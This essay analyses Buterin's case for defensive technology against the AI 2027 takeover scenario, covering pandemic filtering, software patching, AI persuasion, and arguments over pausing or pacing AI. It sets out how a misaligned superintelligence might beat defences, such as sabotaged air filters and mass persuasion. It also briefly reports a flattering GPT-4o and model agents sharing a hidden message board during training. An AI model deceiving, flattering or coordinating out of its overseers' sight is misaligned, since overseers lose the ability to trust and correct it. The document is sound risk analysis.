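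To notice an outbreak of a new disease, people would need to look for germs nobody has seen before. The PCR tests used for Covid can't do this, because they copy a stretch of genetic code that the tester already knows. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of air or sewage can reveal a new germ. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that open monitoring, including of people complaining online about feeling ill, might plausibly have caught Covid a month earlier. If cases double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so the response would start with about a thousandth as many cases.

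To stop the spread, he suggests cleaner air, instant warnings and stronger immune defences. He guesses that ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could cut transmission fourfold, that telling infected people within hours so they can isolate could cut it threefold, and that a simple boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together that is

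4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin's claim that the package would stop every existing airborne disease is true only near the top of his range for its combined effect, "perhaps 10-20x". Measles is about the most contagious disease we have, and in a population with no immunity each case causes 12 to 18 more. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to between 0.7 and 1, so the number of cases would fall or at worst hold steady. A tenfold cut would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, which is enough for an epidemic.

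It also assumes that everyone is covered. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor of k but reaches only a share c of the population, it multiplies transmission by 1 − c(1 − 1/k). If the three measures reach people independently, the results are:

| Share reached by each measure | Total cut | New measles cases per case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.1 to 1.6 |
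| 50% | 2.9-fold | 4.2 to 6.3 |

If the package fails to reach a tenth of the population, measles can spread again. At half coverage, it would nearly stop a disease in which each case causes three more. That would be a great achievement, but it would not stop an engineered plague like the one Buterin himself imagined in the 2024 interview, which spreads as well as measles, kills 45% of its victims and takes a long time to show symptoms.

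Air cleaning could take a long time to reach 90% of buildings. If owners install it only when they replace a building's ventilation, every 20 years on average, half of all buildings would have it after ten years. Buterin argues that a rival AI could fit out buildings much faster. This is a fair reply to AI 2027, but somebody would still have to start the work before the attack.

Once each case causes fewer than one new case, an AI attacker would find it very hard to infect everyone. If each case causes R others, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches 1/(1 − R) people in total, which is ten people at R = 0.9. To infect all 8 billion of us, the AI would then have to infect about 800 million directly, and it is hard to see how it could do that quietly.

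Viliam, a commenter replying under Kokotajlo's repost of the essay, thought a superintelligence would plan around these defences. For example, it could design filters that stop every virus except one, and keep a list of the people who use them. This is a good reason to want filters from several makers who don't rely on the same AI. Buterin also admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which our immune systems might not recognise. He thinks neither would bring the sudden, clean victory that AI 2027 describes.

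Biology may also favour attack for a more basic reason. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction AI may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. An attacker needs only one harmful compound, whereas a drug has to work, be safe and reach patients in time. Filters avoid part of this problem because they work on particles of any kind.

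In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. Some of the 153 participants could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference of one person in groups this small. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but those models are now more than a year old, and so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested only whether AI helps people, whereas the AI in AI 2027 doesn't need a person's help.

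### Software

Buterin thinks the endgame in cybersecurity strongly favours defence, whereas many security professionals think that attackers will always get in and that the best anyone can do is patch quickly and threaten to hit back. His reason is that before releasing a program, its developer can run the same flaw-finding AI that an attacker would use. This is the case in the last row of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table. AI could also help programmers write formal proofs that code does what its specification requires. Sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't spread to the rest of the machine, is already much more common than it was.

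He also cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code. The figures come from a survey he had an AI tool compile, and they assume the best security practice, so they aren't strong evidence about ordinary software.

Buterin's better argument starts from AI 2027, which describes 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write code without security holes, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as it is in the scenario. But this shows only that secure code would be possible, not that defenders would have it, since in the scenario the copies work for the attacker.

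He expects two kinds of bugs to survive. Some will arise because people's intentions are complicated, so the code does exactly what someone asked for but not what they wanted. Others will stay in software that doesn't matter much, because companies would rather add features than fix them. He thinks neither kind will remain in the software that keeps us alive. That division seems too simple, since hospitals and water companies buy a lot of ordinary software.

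Attackers and defenders are both getting better tools quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that an AI can complete alone, based on how long they would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's main measure requires the AI to succeed 80% of the time while processing no more than 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not yet tell whether these results marked the start of a faster trend.

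A model with a high score may still be unable to break into a well-guarded company. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the institute tested Mythos Preview on targets with no security team, no live monitoring and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The scores also don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, since the same skill can find flaws to exploit or to fix.

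In April 2026 Anthropic tried to let defenders use the skill first. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or run important software, and withheld it from the public. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Anthropic was trying to raise D while A was still low.

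The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes one in the OpenBSD operating system that went unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over the internet. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla patched 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually put an end to zero-days, a view Buterin shares. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

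Finding the flaws is no longer the hard part. Anthropic says that progress now depends on how quickly people can check, report and patch them. When it first announced the model, 99% of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still open. That was to be expected within weeks of finding them, but it matters a great deal for the theory, which assumes that defenders fix whatever they find. If they fix only a fraction f, the attacker is left with

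A × (1 − f × D/N)

With 100 flaws and f = 0.5, the attacker's total rises until both sides have found every flaw, then stays at 50. It eventually falls only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find, and it approaches zero only if they fix almost all of them.

Defenders also have a deadline, since the best open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only months. If a model like Mythos Preview becomes available to everyone after six months, defenders would have to patch about 55 flaws a day to fix 10,000 by then. Large software firms can probably manage their share.

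A patch protects only the customers who install it, and it shows everyone else where the hole was. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful result about scaling assumes that organisations invest in defence. The paper takes for granted that many leading technology companies, which it calls leading-edge, will do so, but much of the danger lies with the trailing-edge organisations that don't keep up. A small hospital with one overworked technician isn't making the extra investment that would move it down Garfinkel and Dafoe's table.

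A system with several layers of defence can fail at one layer and still stop an attack, so it is not quite true that its defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once, as people often say. If an attacker has to get through three independent barriers and has a 10% chance at each, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. But if it attacks 1,000 such systems independently, it has a 63% chance of breaking into at least one. That may be enough protection for Buterin's argument, which requires only that the leading AI can't disable all the defences at once. It is too little where a single break-in would be a catastrophe, as it might be at a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses.

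### Persuasion

If an AI could convince enough people that nobody needs protecting from it, the filters and patches would never appear. Buterin welcomes the breakup of the internet into smaller communities because an AI then can't win everyone over in one place. He also wants each person to have an AI on their own device that acts in their interest and warns them about tricks. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for dubious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours.

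A superintelligent persuader would then be up against both you and a slightly less intelligent adviser. Buterin admits that it would be very hard to give everyone such an adviser in the few years that AI 2027 allows. He thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and engineers who make the crucial decisions, and says that many of them already consult several AIs.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This supports Buterin's worry more than his solution. People in such experiments face the persuader alone, so the results don't show how they would do with an adviser. Researchers could test this by giving an adviser to a random half of the participants.

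An adviser might help without winning the argument, by pointing out that a claim is false, that the person has heard only one side, or that they don't have to decide right away. Similarly, a slightly weaker chess player can often see that a move is bad without being able to beat the person who suggested it.

But there is no finite list of human weaknesses to patch, so persuasion has no equivalent of the table's last row. People also have to like the adviser enough to keep using it, and the users who gave a flattering version of ChatGPT a thumbs-up in April 2025 might not keep an app that tells them they are being fooled. Kokotajlo also asks where a trustworthy adviser would come from. In AI 2027's dark ending, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone until it is too late, and the only other AI of comparable strength is Chinese and also misaligned. American leaders wouldn't trust its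 advice, and he thinks they would be right not to.

Personal advisers are a promising defence against human swindlers and against AIs that have trustworthy rivals. They can defend against a misaligned superintelligence only if someone has already solved alignment.

### Whether anyone builds the defences in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, raised a simpler objection in a comment under Kokotajlo's post. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions that other AIs have encouraged, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. He said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay and was addressing anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead. He added that people don't do the obvious things even after a disaster. After Covid, governments neither stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested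 heavily in defences against the next one.

Buterin had made much the same complaint a year earlier. He told 80,000 Hours that every room should have air filters or ultraviolet lamps, but that hardly anyone was installing them, even though everyone who thinks about clean indoor air agrees it is important. He thought many such measures would need no coercion and at most $5 billion of public money, or about 60 cents per person worldwide. He said that people were so tired of lockdowns that they stopped thinking about disease altogether, and that the news moved on when Russia invaded Ukraine.

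He and Yudkowsky therefore agree about how people have behaved but disagree about whether they can do better. 80,000 Hours also recorded Buterin's view that Covid was just bad enough to cause an argument but not to settle it. He thinks everyone would have agreed to shut things down in the first two months if it had killed 45% of the people it infected. This view has some merit, but it isn't very comforting, because the warnings we get from AI may well also be too mild to settle the argument.

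Project Glasswing is a better reply to Yudkowsky. Defenders got the model before the public did, and they fixed flaws that no criminal was known to have used. Companies and governments also spent years repairing old programs that would have misread the year 2000. In both cases, though, the people who paid for the repairs owned the systems at risk and already employed engineers who could do the work. Clean air mostly helps people who don't pay for it, and no one is responsible for the air in every restaurant, so Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against clean air than against software.

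This suggests that defences will be uneven. A wealthy company with a reputation to lose will have good defences, and an attacker who wants to do the most harm will look for weaker ones.

### Armouring sheep and hunting wolves

Buterin wants defences that "armor the sheep" and distrusts those that "hunt down all the wolves". Finding every attacker would require something like the worldwide surveillance Bostrom describes. Only a single world power could run such a system, and a strong AI might capture the system and use it against us. Buterin thinks we should do the hard work of making the world less fragile instead.

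Kokotajlo said this might be the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He too would rather strengthen defences where possible, but he thinks it sometimes isn't. His example is murder, which we prevent by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is similarly to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, in which case weaker ones could perhaps be misaligned without disaster. He believes that attack generally beats defence with AI, and wants countries to regulate its development together through a body about as powerful as the UN Security Council.

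Abram Demski also objected that Buterin answers the particular attacks in AI 2027, but a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any that people can describe. Nobody in 1900 would have thought to defend a city's computers. The objection is hard to answer because any list of defences leaves something out, but some protection works even against attacks nobody has imagined. A town with its own power, food and water, for example, copes better with most disasters. An AI also can't be sure that an untried plan will work the first time, and Buterin needs only enough doubt to deter it. Kokotajlo granted that reality would probably be messier than the scenario, more like a war than a single clean strike, but he still expected humanity to lose if the first superintelligence were misaligned and the US government trusted it.

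They disagree less than it seems about whether to restrain attackers or toughen victims. Buterin also supports restraining potential attackers, through a treaty to limit the most advanced AI hardware. He adds that the two approaches can support each other, since many of the tools that make a chip hard to hack would also let inspectors check that a country is keeping to the treaty.

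## Which premises depend on when AI arrives and how fast it improves

Buterin wants a hardware treaty to gain time, which helps only if people use it. Each of the three premises requires different work in that time: companies have to find and fix faults in their models, weaker developers have to catch up with the leader, and everyone else has to install defences. Slower AI progress helps with more of this work than a later arrival date does.

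### How many repairs there is time for

The long-run argument for selection doesn't depend on when AI arrives. If whatever captures more energy tends to spread, that is as true in 2057 as in 2027, and no delay could confirm or refute it. Verdon likewise gave no date when he said on Manifold that things get better "on a sufficient timescale", with occasional fluctuations. On an evolutionary timescale, those fluctuations could include catastrophes as large as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

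Market discipline depends on people noticing failures and companies fixing them, so it needs time for several rounds. Suppose two years pass between the first AI models whose faults do serious harm and the first models that nobody could correct. If a company takes three months to notice a fault, understand it and release a better model, there is time for eight rounds. If each round removes half of the remaining faults, about 0.4% remain after eight. If AI improves five times as fast but each round still takes three months, the two years shrink to less than five months, which allows only one full round and leaves half the faults in place.

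AI could speed up the repairs too, but noticing the fault is often the slow part. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because anyone could see the flattery. The message board its agents shared was much harder to see. The blogger Zvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models had access to the board during months of training, and that OpenAI detected it only after the attack on Hugging Face.

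Faster progress may also mean that more of the danger arises where customers can't see it. In Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an interview with Matt Perault of a16z, the host said he worried more than Perault did about secretive research, in which companies use AI to do AI research, start very large training runs without careful testing along the way, and use models internally without the safety standards they apply to public releases. Some of the harm might be irreversible, and he thought only prevention could really protect against that. If a company's own AI does most of its research, the company could build and replace several generations of models before releasing one to the public.

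Slow progress doesn't guarantee good selection either. In the earlier example, automated firms took fifty years to push people out of most of the economy, and that time helps only if voters use it.

When the leading AI company is only slightly ahead, market discipline is stronger, because customers can leave a careless company only if another sells something nearly as good. But a small lead also makes a company more likely to fall behind if it stops to run tests, which is presumably why Anthropic now promises to pause only if it is well ahead of its competitors.

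### The same lag at a higher speed

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average this year. How much that matters for the balance premise depends on how fast the leader is moving. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag is worth

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

At five times that pace it is worth 25. By Epoch AI's scores, that is about the distance from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to GPT-5, which followed in August 2025. (Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 8 points are about four months' progress would give gaps of 8 and 40.)

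A large gap could open between the leader and its rival even if the rival makes no mistakes. Suppose AI makes research five times faster once it reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there four months before its rival. During those four months, the leader makes 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the level where the leader started. The leader is now ahead by 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap stays that size after the rival speeds up too, although the rival still reaches each level only four months after the leader.

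Index points measure test performance, not power. There is no reason to think a 25-point advantage is five times as useful in a war as a 5-point one, and the points also leave out chips, factories and allies. So we can't use the calculation to work out when a rival would become too weak to stop a takeover.

Nobody knows whether the pace will rise fivefold. Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher whom Zvi quotes, expects a much larger increase. He thinks several American companies are about to automate all of AI research, and that improvements as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which used to take three to six months, will then come at least every 24 hours. At that pace, a rival four months behind would be about 120 such improvements behind.

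Hammond also fitted a straight line to the timing of model releases and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he questioned whether daily releases would make sense. If he fitted the line to the shrinking intervals between releases, it will soon reach zero and then go negative, so it is poor evidence.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he does not expect the AI 2027 scenario. Even so, his estimate implies about a one-in-five chance that the balance premise will be tested under the hardest conditions within a few years.

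The arrival date affects balance only indirectly, by changing how many developers can keep up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that have been able to afford the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now costs, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leaders. A later arrival could mean fewer rivals if that cost keeps rising, or more if it falls.

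### A head start for slow work

Buterin's claim that superintelligence is less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, fits the defence premise best. Suppose that each year about a tenth of the buildings that still lack clean air get it. After *t* years, the share of buildings covered is

C = 1 − e^(−*t*/10)

| Years of preparation | Share covered |
|---|---|
| 3 | 26% |
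| 10 | 63% |
| 30 | 95% |

This illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it, because the ten years in the formula are an assumption. On this curve, the early years of delay are worth the most. The seven years from year 3 to year 10 add 37 percentage points, and the next twenty add only 32.

The curve also depends on people starting to prepare now. If everyone waits until AI is plainly dangerous before buying a filter, having AI arrive twenty years later wouldn't help, because they would still have to do all the work after it arrives. At that point, only slower improvement in AI would help.

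In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin argues that a three-year timeline isn't hopeless, because strong AI would speed up defence too. He agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. But in the scenario's far more advanced world, he expects at least some people would have a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them as new infections appear, and that factories could make protective equipment locally, without global supply chains.

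This works better as a reply to the scenario than as a forecast, because AI won't speed up every part of the work equally. Suppose that four of the ten years in the formula go on things AI could do quickly, such as design, simulation and paperwork. The other six go on making the equipment, installing it and getting people to agree to it. If AI does its part *s* times faster, the ten years become

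4/*s* + 6

With *s* = 10, the total time is 6.4 years, and coverage after three years rises from 26% to 37%. Infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 39%. If robots and willing owners also cut the six years unaffected by AI speed to 1.6, the total falls to two years and coverage after three years reaches 78%.

AI 2027 includes the robots, so Buterin can reasonably assume them when he argues against it. It is harder to assume that owners will be willing to adopt defences. Buterin himself complains that large parts of government still run on pen and paper for no good security reason. Some delays also exist to keep people safe. A vaccine trial, for example, has to last long enough for side effects to appear. Attackers need nobody's consent or approval, so a general speed-up in technology may help them before it helps defenders.

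Software has fewer physical delays but many institutional ones. In *AI #191*, Zvi describes a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. A leak made the flaw public a day before a fix was available, and he thinks it probably doomed many small sites. The fix came quickly enough, but sites whose owners have forgotten them have no one to install it.

Some kinds of protection don't exist yet. *We're Not Ready*, an essay about pausing AI, puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%, and argues that sufficient protection couldn't realistically be ready by then. Information security could take years to build up. Alignment needs scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict, so even decades might not be enough. A later arrival makes a breakthrough more likely, but the coverage curve can't be used to estimate by how much.

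### The time before a capability spreads

Defenders may also get some time after a dangerous capability appears. At first only one or two leading companies have it. Others then learn to reproduce it more cheaply, until almost anyone can use it. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval the "adaptation buffer". She wanted society to use this time to become more resilient, because she doubted that anyone could permanently stop such capabilities from spreading.

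Hammond argues that delays in human work used to leave gaps between new models, giving researchers time to examine the latest one and other people time to strengthen their systems. He says automated research would close those gaps, so he wants the few leading companies to agree to leave gaps deliberately.

If followers stay *g* index points behind and gain *v* points a year, the adaptation buffer lasts *g*/*v* years. With a 5-point gap, that is four months at 15 points a year and 24 days at five times that pace.

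A faster pace therefore makes either balance or defence harder to maintain. If followers stay four months behind, defenders still have four months, but the gap grows to 25 points and the followers are less able to resist the leader. If followers stay 5 points behind, the balance holds up better, but the capability reaches everyone in 24 days. Defenders with better AI might do four months' worth of programming in that time, but they couldn't replace the ventilation in a hospital.

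The length of the lead has the same mixed effect. A long lead gives defenders more time before criminals and terrorists get a capability, provided the leader lets them use it first. But if the leader's own AI is the attacker, a long lead leaves everyone else to defend themselves with much weaker systems.

### Whether delay makes the jump bigger

Some people think that delay would make AI more dangerous. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came soon, because less unused computing power would have piled up. That September, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar argument against a pause. She argued that if governments banned large training runs while companies kept buying chips, the first developers to resume training could make years of progress at once.

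Suppose AI progress depends only on chips. Governments ban training for two years, the stock of chips grows as before, and developers then take six months to put all of it to use. After two and a half years, AI is as advanced as it would have been without the ban, but all the progress has happened in the last six months, at five times the normal pace. A dangerous level of AI that developers would have reached after one year arrives after about 2.2 years instead. Whether the ban helps depends on whether the delay matters more than the faster pace that follows.

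The example exaggerates the jump. Progress also depends on experiments with large models, and nobody can store those up while training is illegal. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, although they would still want some to run existing models. Governments could also raise the limit gradually, for instance by letting developers double their computing power each year after the ban, so that the stored chips come into use over several years.

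Second Thoughts reports that in 2022 factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown about a thousandfold since the start of that year, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the supply would grow fivefold during a one-year ban on training. The newsletter expects some of the advantages behind this growth to run out. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the supply would only double during the ban.

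They have not run out yet. Hammond says that the latest capabilities came mostly from existing data centres, and that companies are about to switch on many times more computing power. So the argument still counts against an abrupt ban on training that lets construction continue. It would also count against Buterin's soft pause if governments switched all the hardware back on at once.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht makes a broader case against a pause, aimed at people who care mainly about catastrophe. He argues that the most likely versions of a pause would be a huge setback for safety, and that the idea lacks lasting political support and is making the politics of AI worse. The reply *contra leicht on ai pauses* objects that his essay contains more claims than arguments. For example, Leicht warns that a government could actually enact a pause, which is bad news only if a pause is bound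 to turn out badly.

Pauses work in different ways, so this is hard to settle for all of them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez propose a moratorium on data centres. Whatever its other faults, it would leave fewer unused chips, so the argument about stored computing power counts in its favour.

### Whether delay hands the lead to a rival

The other common argument against delay is that a rival state won't slow down too. In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected a significant slowdown on the grounds that the United States must not give up its lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a slowdown but shares part of this worry. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him as writing that not building the technology may put it "in the hands of authoritarian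 powers".

A country that is ahead can slow down alone for a while. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its old pace, while China carries on as before. China draws level after

*L*/(1 − *s*) months

If the United States has a six-month lead and slows to half the pace, China catches up in a year. The United States makes six months' progress in that year, so it gains six months. If it slows to a quarter of the pace, China catches up in eight months, and the United States again gains six. However it slows down, it can't gain more time than its lead before China catches up.

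Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about six or seven months behind the leading models. If that is the real lead, Amodei needs roughly two to four times as much time as the United States can gain alone. Some of the followers would also slow down if the leaders did, because they learn from the leaders' models. Getting the full year or two would still require an agreement with China or a way to slow its progress.

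Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi also quotes, doubts that a developer should carry on just because its rivals do. Suppose two developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing human extinction. The combined chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, if both continue, and 20% if one stops. A developer that stops alone cuts everyone's chance of dying by 16 points, including that of its own people, and may make it easier for the other to stop. Irving adds that this depends on how dangerous the work is. If each developer's risk were 0.1%, stopping would reduce the total risk by only about a tenth of a point, and the developer would lose the race. Zvi wasn't convinced that things were bad enough yet, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

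Buterin sees a single dominant AI as a danger in itself, and he disagrees with the common advice that a well-meaning person should join a leading lab and help it win faster. Trump's argument is mainly about which country wins the AI race. It is relevant to catastrophe only if Chinese developers would be more careless than American ones, or if the race itself makes both sides careless. The second possibility is a reason to slow down.

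An agreement with China looks difficult but not absurd. Patel says that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the pace of AI progress but agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Hammond would start with an agreement among American companies, which would need exemptions from competition law, and deal with China afterwards. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Beijing first reacted to Amodei's proposal by denouncing it as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook".

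### Eight years or four

Buterin and Verdon argued about speed in a debate that a16z crypto released on 25 March 2026. Coinlive reports that Buterin did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four. He said a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay would be unacceptable. He also argued that computing power alone can't speed up progress that takes account of people and their circumstances. He called it an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" when some people in an American city build advanced technology while others there are homeless.

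The break-even formula for delay gives some support to both of his judgements. If AI would prevent every death, a four-year delay saves present lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 3 percentage points. That is about a third of the 8 or 9% risk that Buterin gave in 2024, so he must think four years would lower the risk a lot, or that AI would prevent fewer deaths. A delay of four hundred years would have to lower the risk by more than 300 points, which is impossible.

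The podcast's description of the debate sums up e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". Verdon gave a fuller explanation of why he opposes stopping when he spoke to Hsu on Manifold a few months later. He said nobody can estimate what people would lose by "killing AI in the womb", because AI helps invent other technologies and improve itself. He compared worried people to someone who sees a bottle at the edge of a table and can't bear not knowing whether it will fall. He said they would rather force an outcome they can control than take a risk for a great reward.

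Verdon's argument works better against a four-hundred-year delay, which Buterin already rejects, than against a four-year one. A four-year delay would postpone the reward, and plenty of uncertainty would remain when it ended. The argument would apply to the shorter delay if governments that had learned to stop AI never let it start again. Verdon probably expects that, given how much he distrusts governments.

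The two men are closer on whether anyone can choose the speed. Buterin questioned whether humanity can take the eight-year path. Verdon told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress and can only avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way. That is compatible with his warning about what would be lost by stopping, because a single country could stop its own AI and lose the benefits while the rest of the world carried on.

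### Answers to the calls for pacing

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In an essay of 12 September, Amodei called on the companies themselves to slow down. Sharma reports that Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception. He considers the situation "totally different" now that researchers can study systems that do these things. If he is right, a year of slower progress is worth more today than it would have been in 2023.

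Altman agreed with him, but stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Zvi thinks many opponents have misunderstood the petition's supporters, most of whom would be happy with AI progress that is very fast by historical standards and want to avoid only a far more extreme acceleration. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the petition, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Zvi believes sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will improve if nobody intervenes.

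Verdon doubts there will be a fast takeoff. If he is right, a limit of the kind Ball describes would hardly affect anyone, because AI progress would rarely be fast enough to reach it. Accelerationists could reply that a government able to enforce a high limit could later lower it. This fear is reasonable, but it is about political power, not about losing AI's benefits.

Other critics questioned the companies' motives. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called their proposals self-serving because competition was "coming up fast" and a slowdown would help the companies already in front. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier," according to Asianet Newsable. He said they should slow their own work if their unreleased models were really dangerous, but should not seek special treatment from regulators.

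Burry's objection depends on who has to slow down. A rule that slows every developer equally lets the leaders keep their lead. If only the leaders slow down, as Sacks suggests, their rivals catch up, which narrows the capability gap that Verdon calls the greatest danger. An accelerationist who relies on the balance premise therefore has a good reason to support slowing only the leaders. But doing so would shorten the adaptation buffer and give defenders less warning, because the leaders would reach each new capability later while their rivals reached it as soon as before.

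Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who favours decentralised acceleration, finds much of the new concern reasonable but thinks it is mixed with self-interest and a kind of elitism. He doesn't divide people into good and bad, so he doubts that safety depends on getting AGI into the right hands. In his theory, people and organisations turn harmful when something pushes them out of balance, usually in a struggle with others over limited resources. The race between AI companies seems to be such a struggle, so his theory offers some support for the slowdown he criticises.

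Goertzel's forecast is much less comfortable than Verdon's. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he expects AGI in 2029 and superintelligence months later. That would leave very little time for markets to correct, for weaker developers to catch up or for anyone to install defences, yet he wants to go faster. Part of his hope is that a superintelligence would very probably become compassionate even if it started out nasty. He says he has tried to convince himself of this but hasn't "quite managed to yet".

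### The premises compared

The three premises depend on timing in different ways:

| Premise | Arrival date | Pace | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Hardly matters to the long-run argument, which names no date | Matters a lot to market correction, because faster growth leaves fewer rounds of failure and repair | Works both ways: a close rival gives customers a choice but makes it costly to stop for safety |
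| Balance | Matters only indirectly, through the number of developers who can keep up | Matters a lot, because the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability | Matters most, because rivals that are too far behind can't resist the leader |
| Defence | Matters a lot for slow physical defences, if people start early | Matters a lot, because faster spread shortens the adaptation buffer and AI can speed up only part of the defenders' work | Works both ways: a long lead delays misuse by others but leaves people weaker against the leader |
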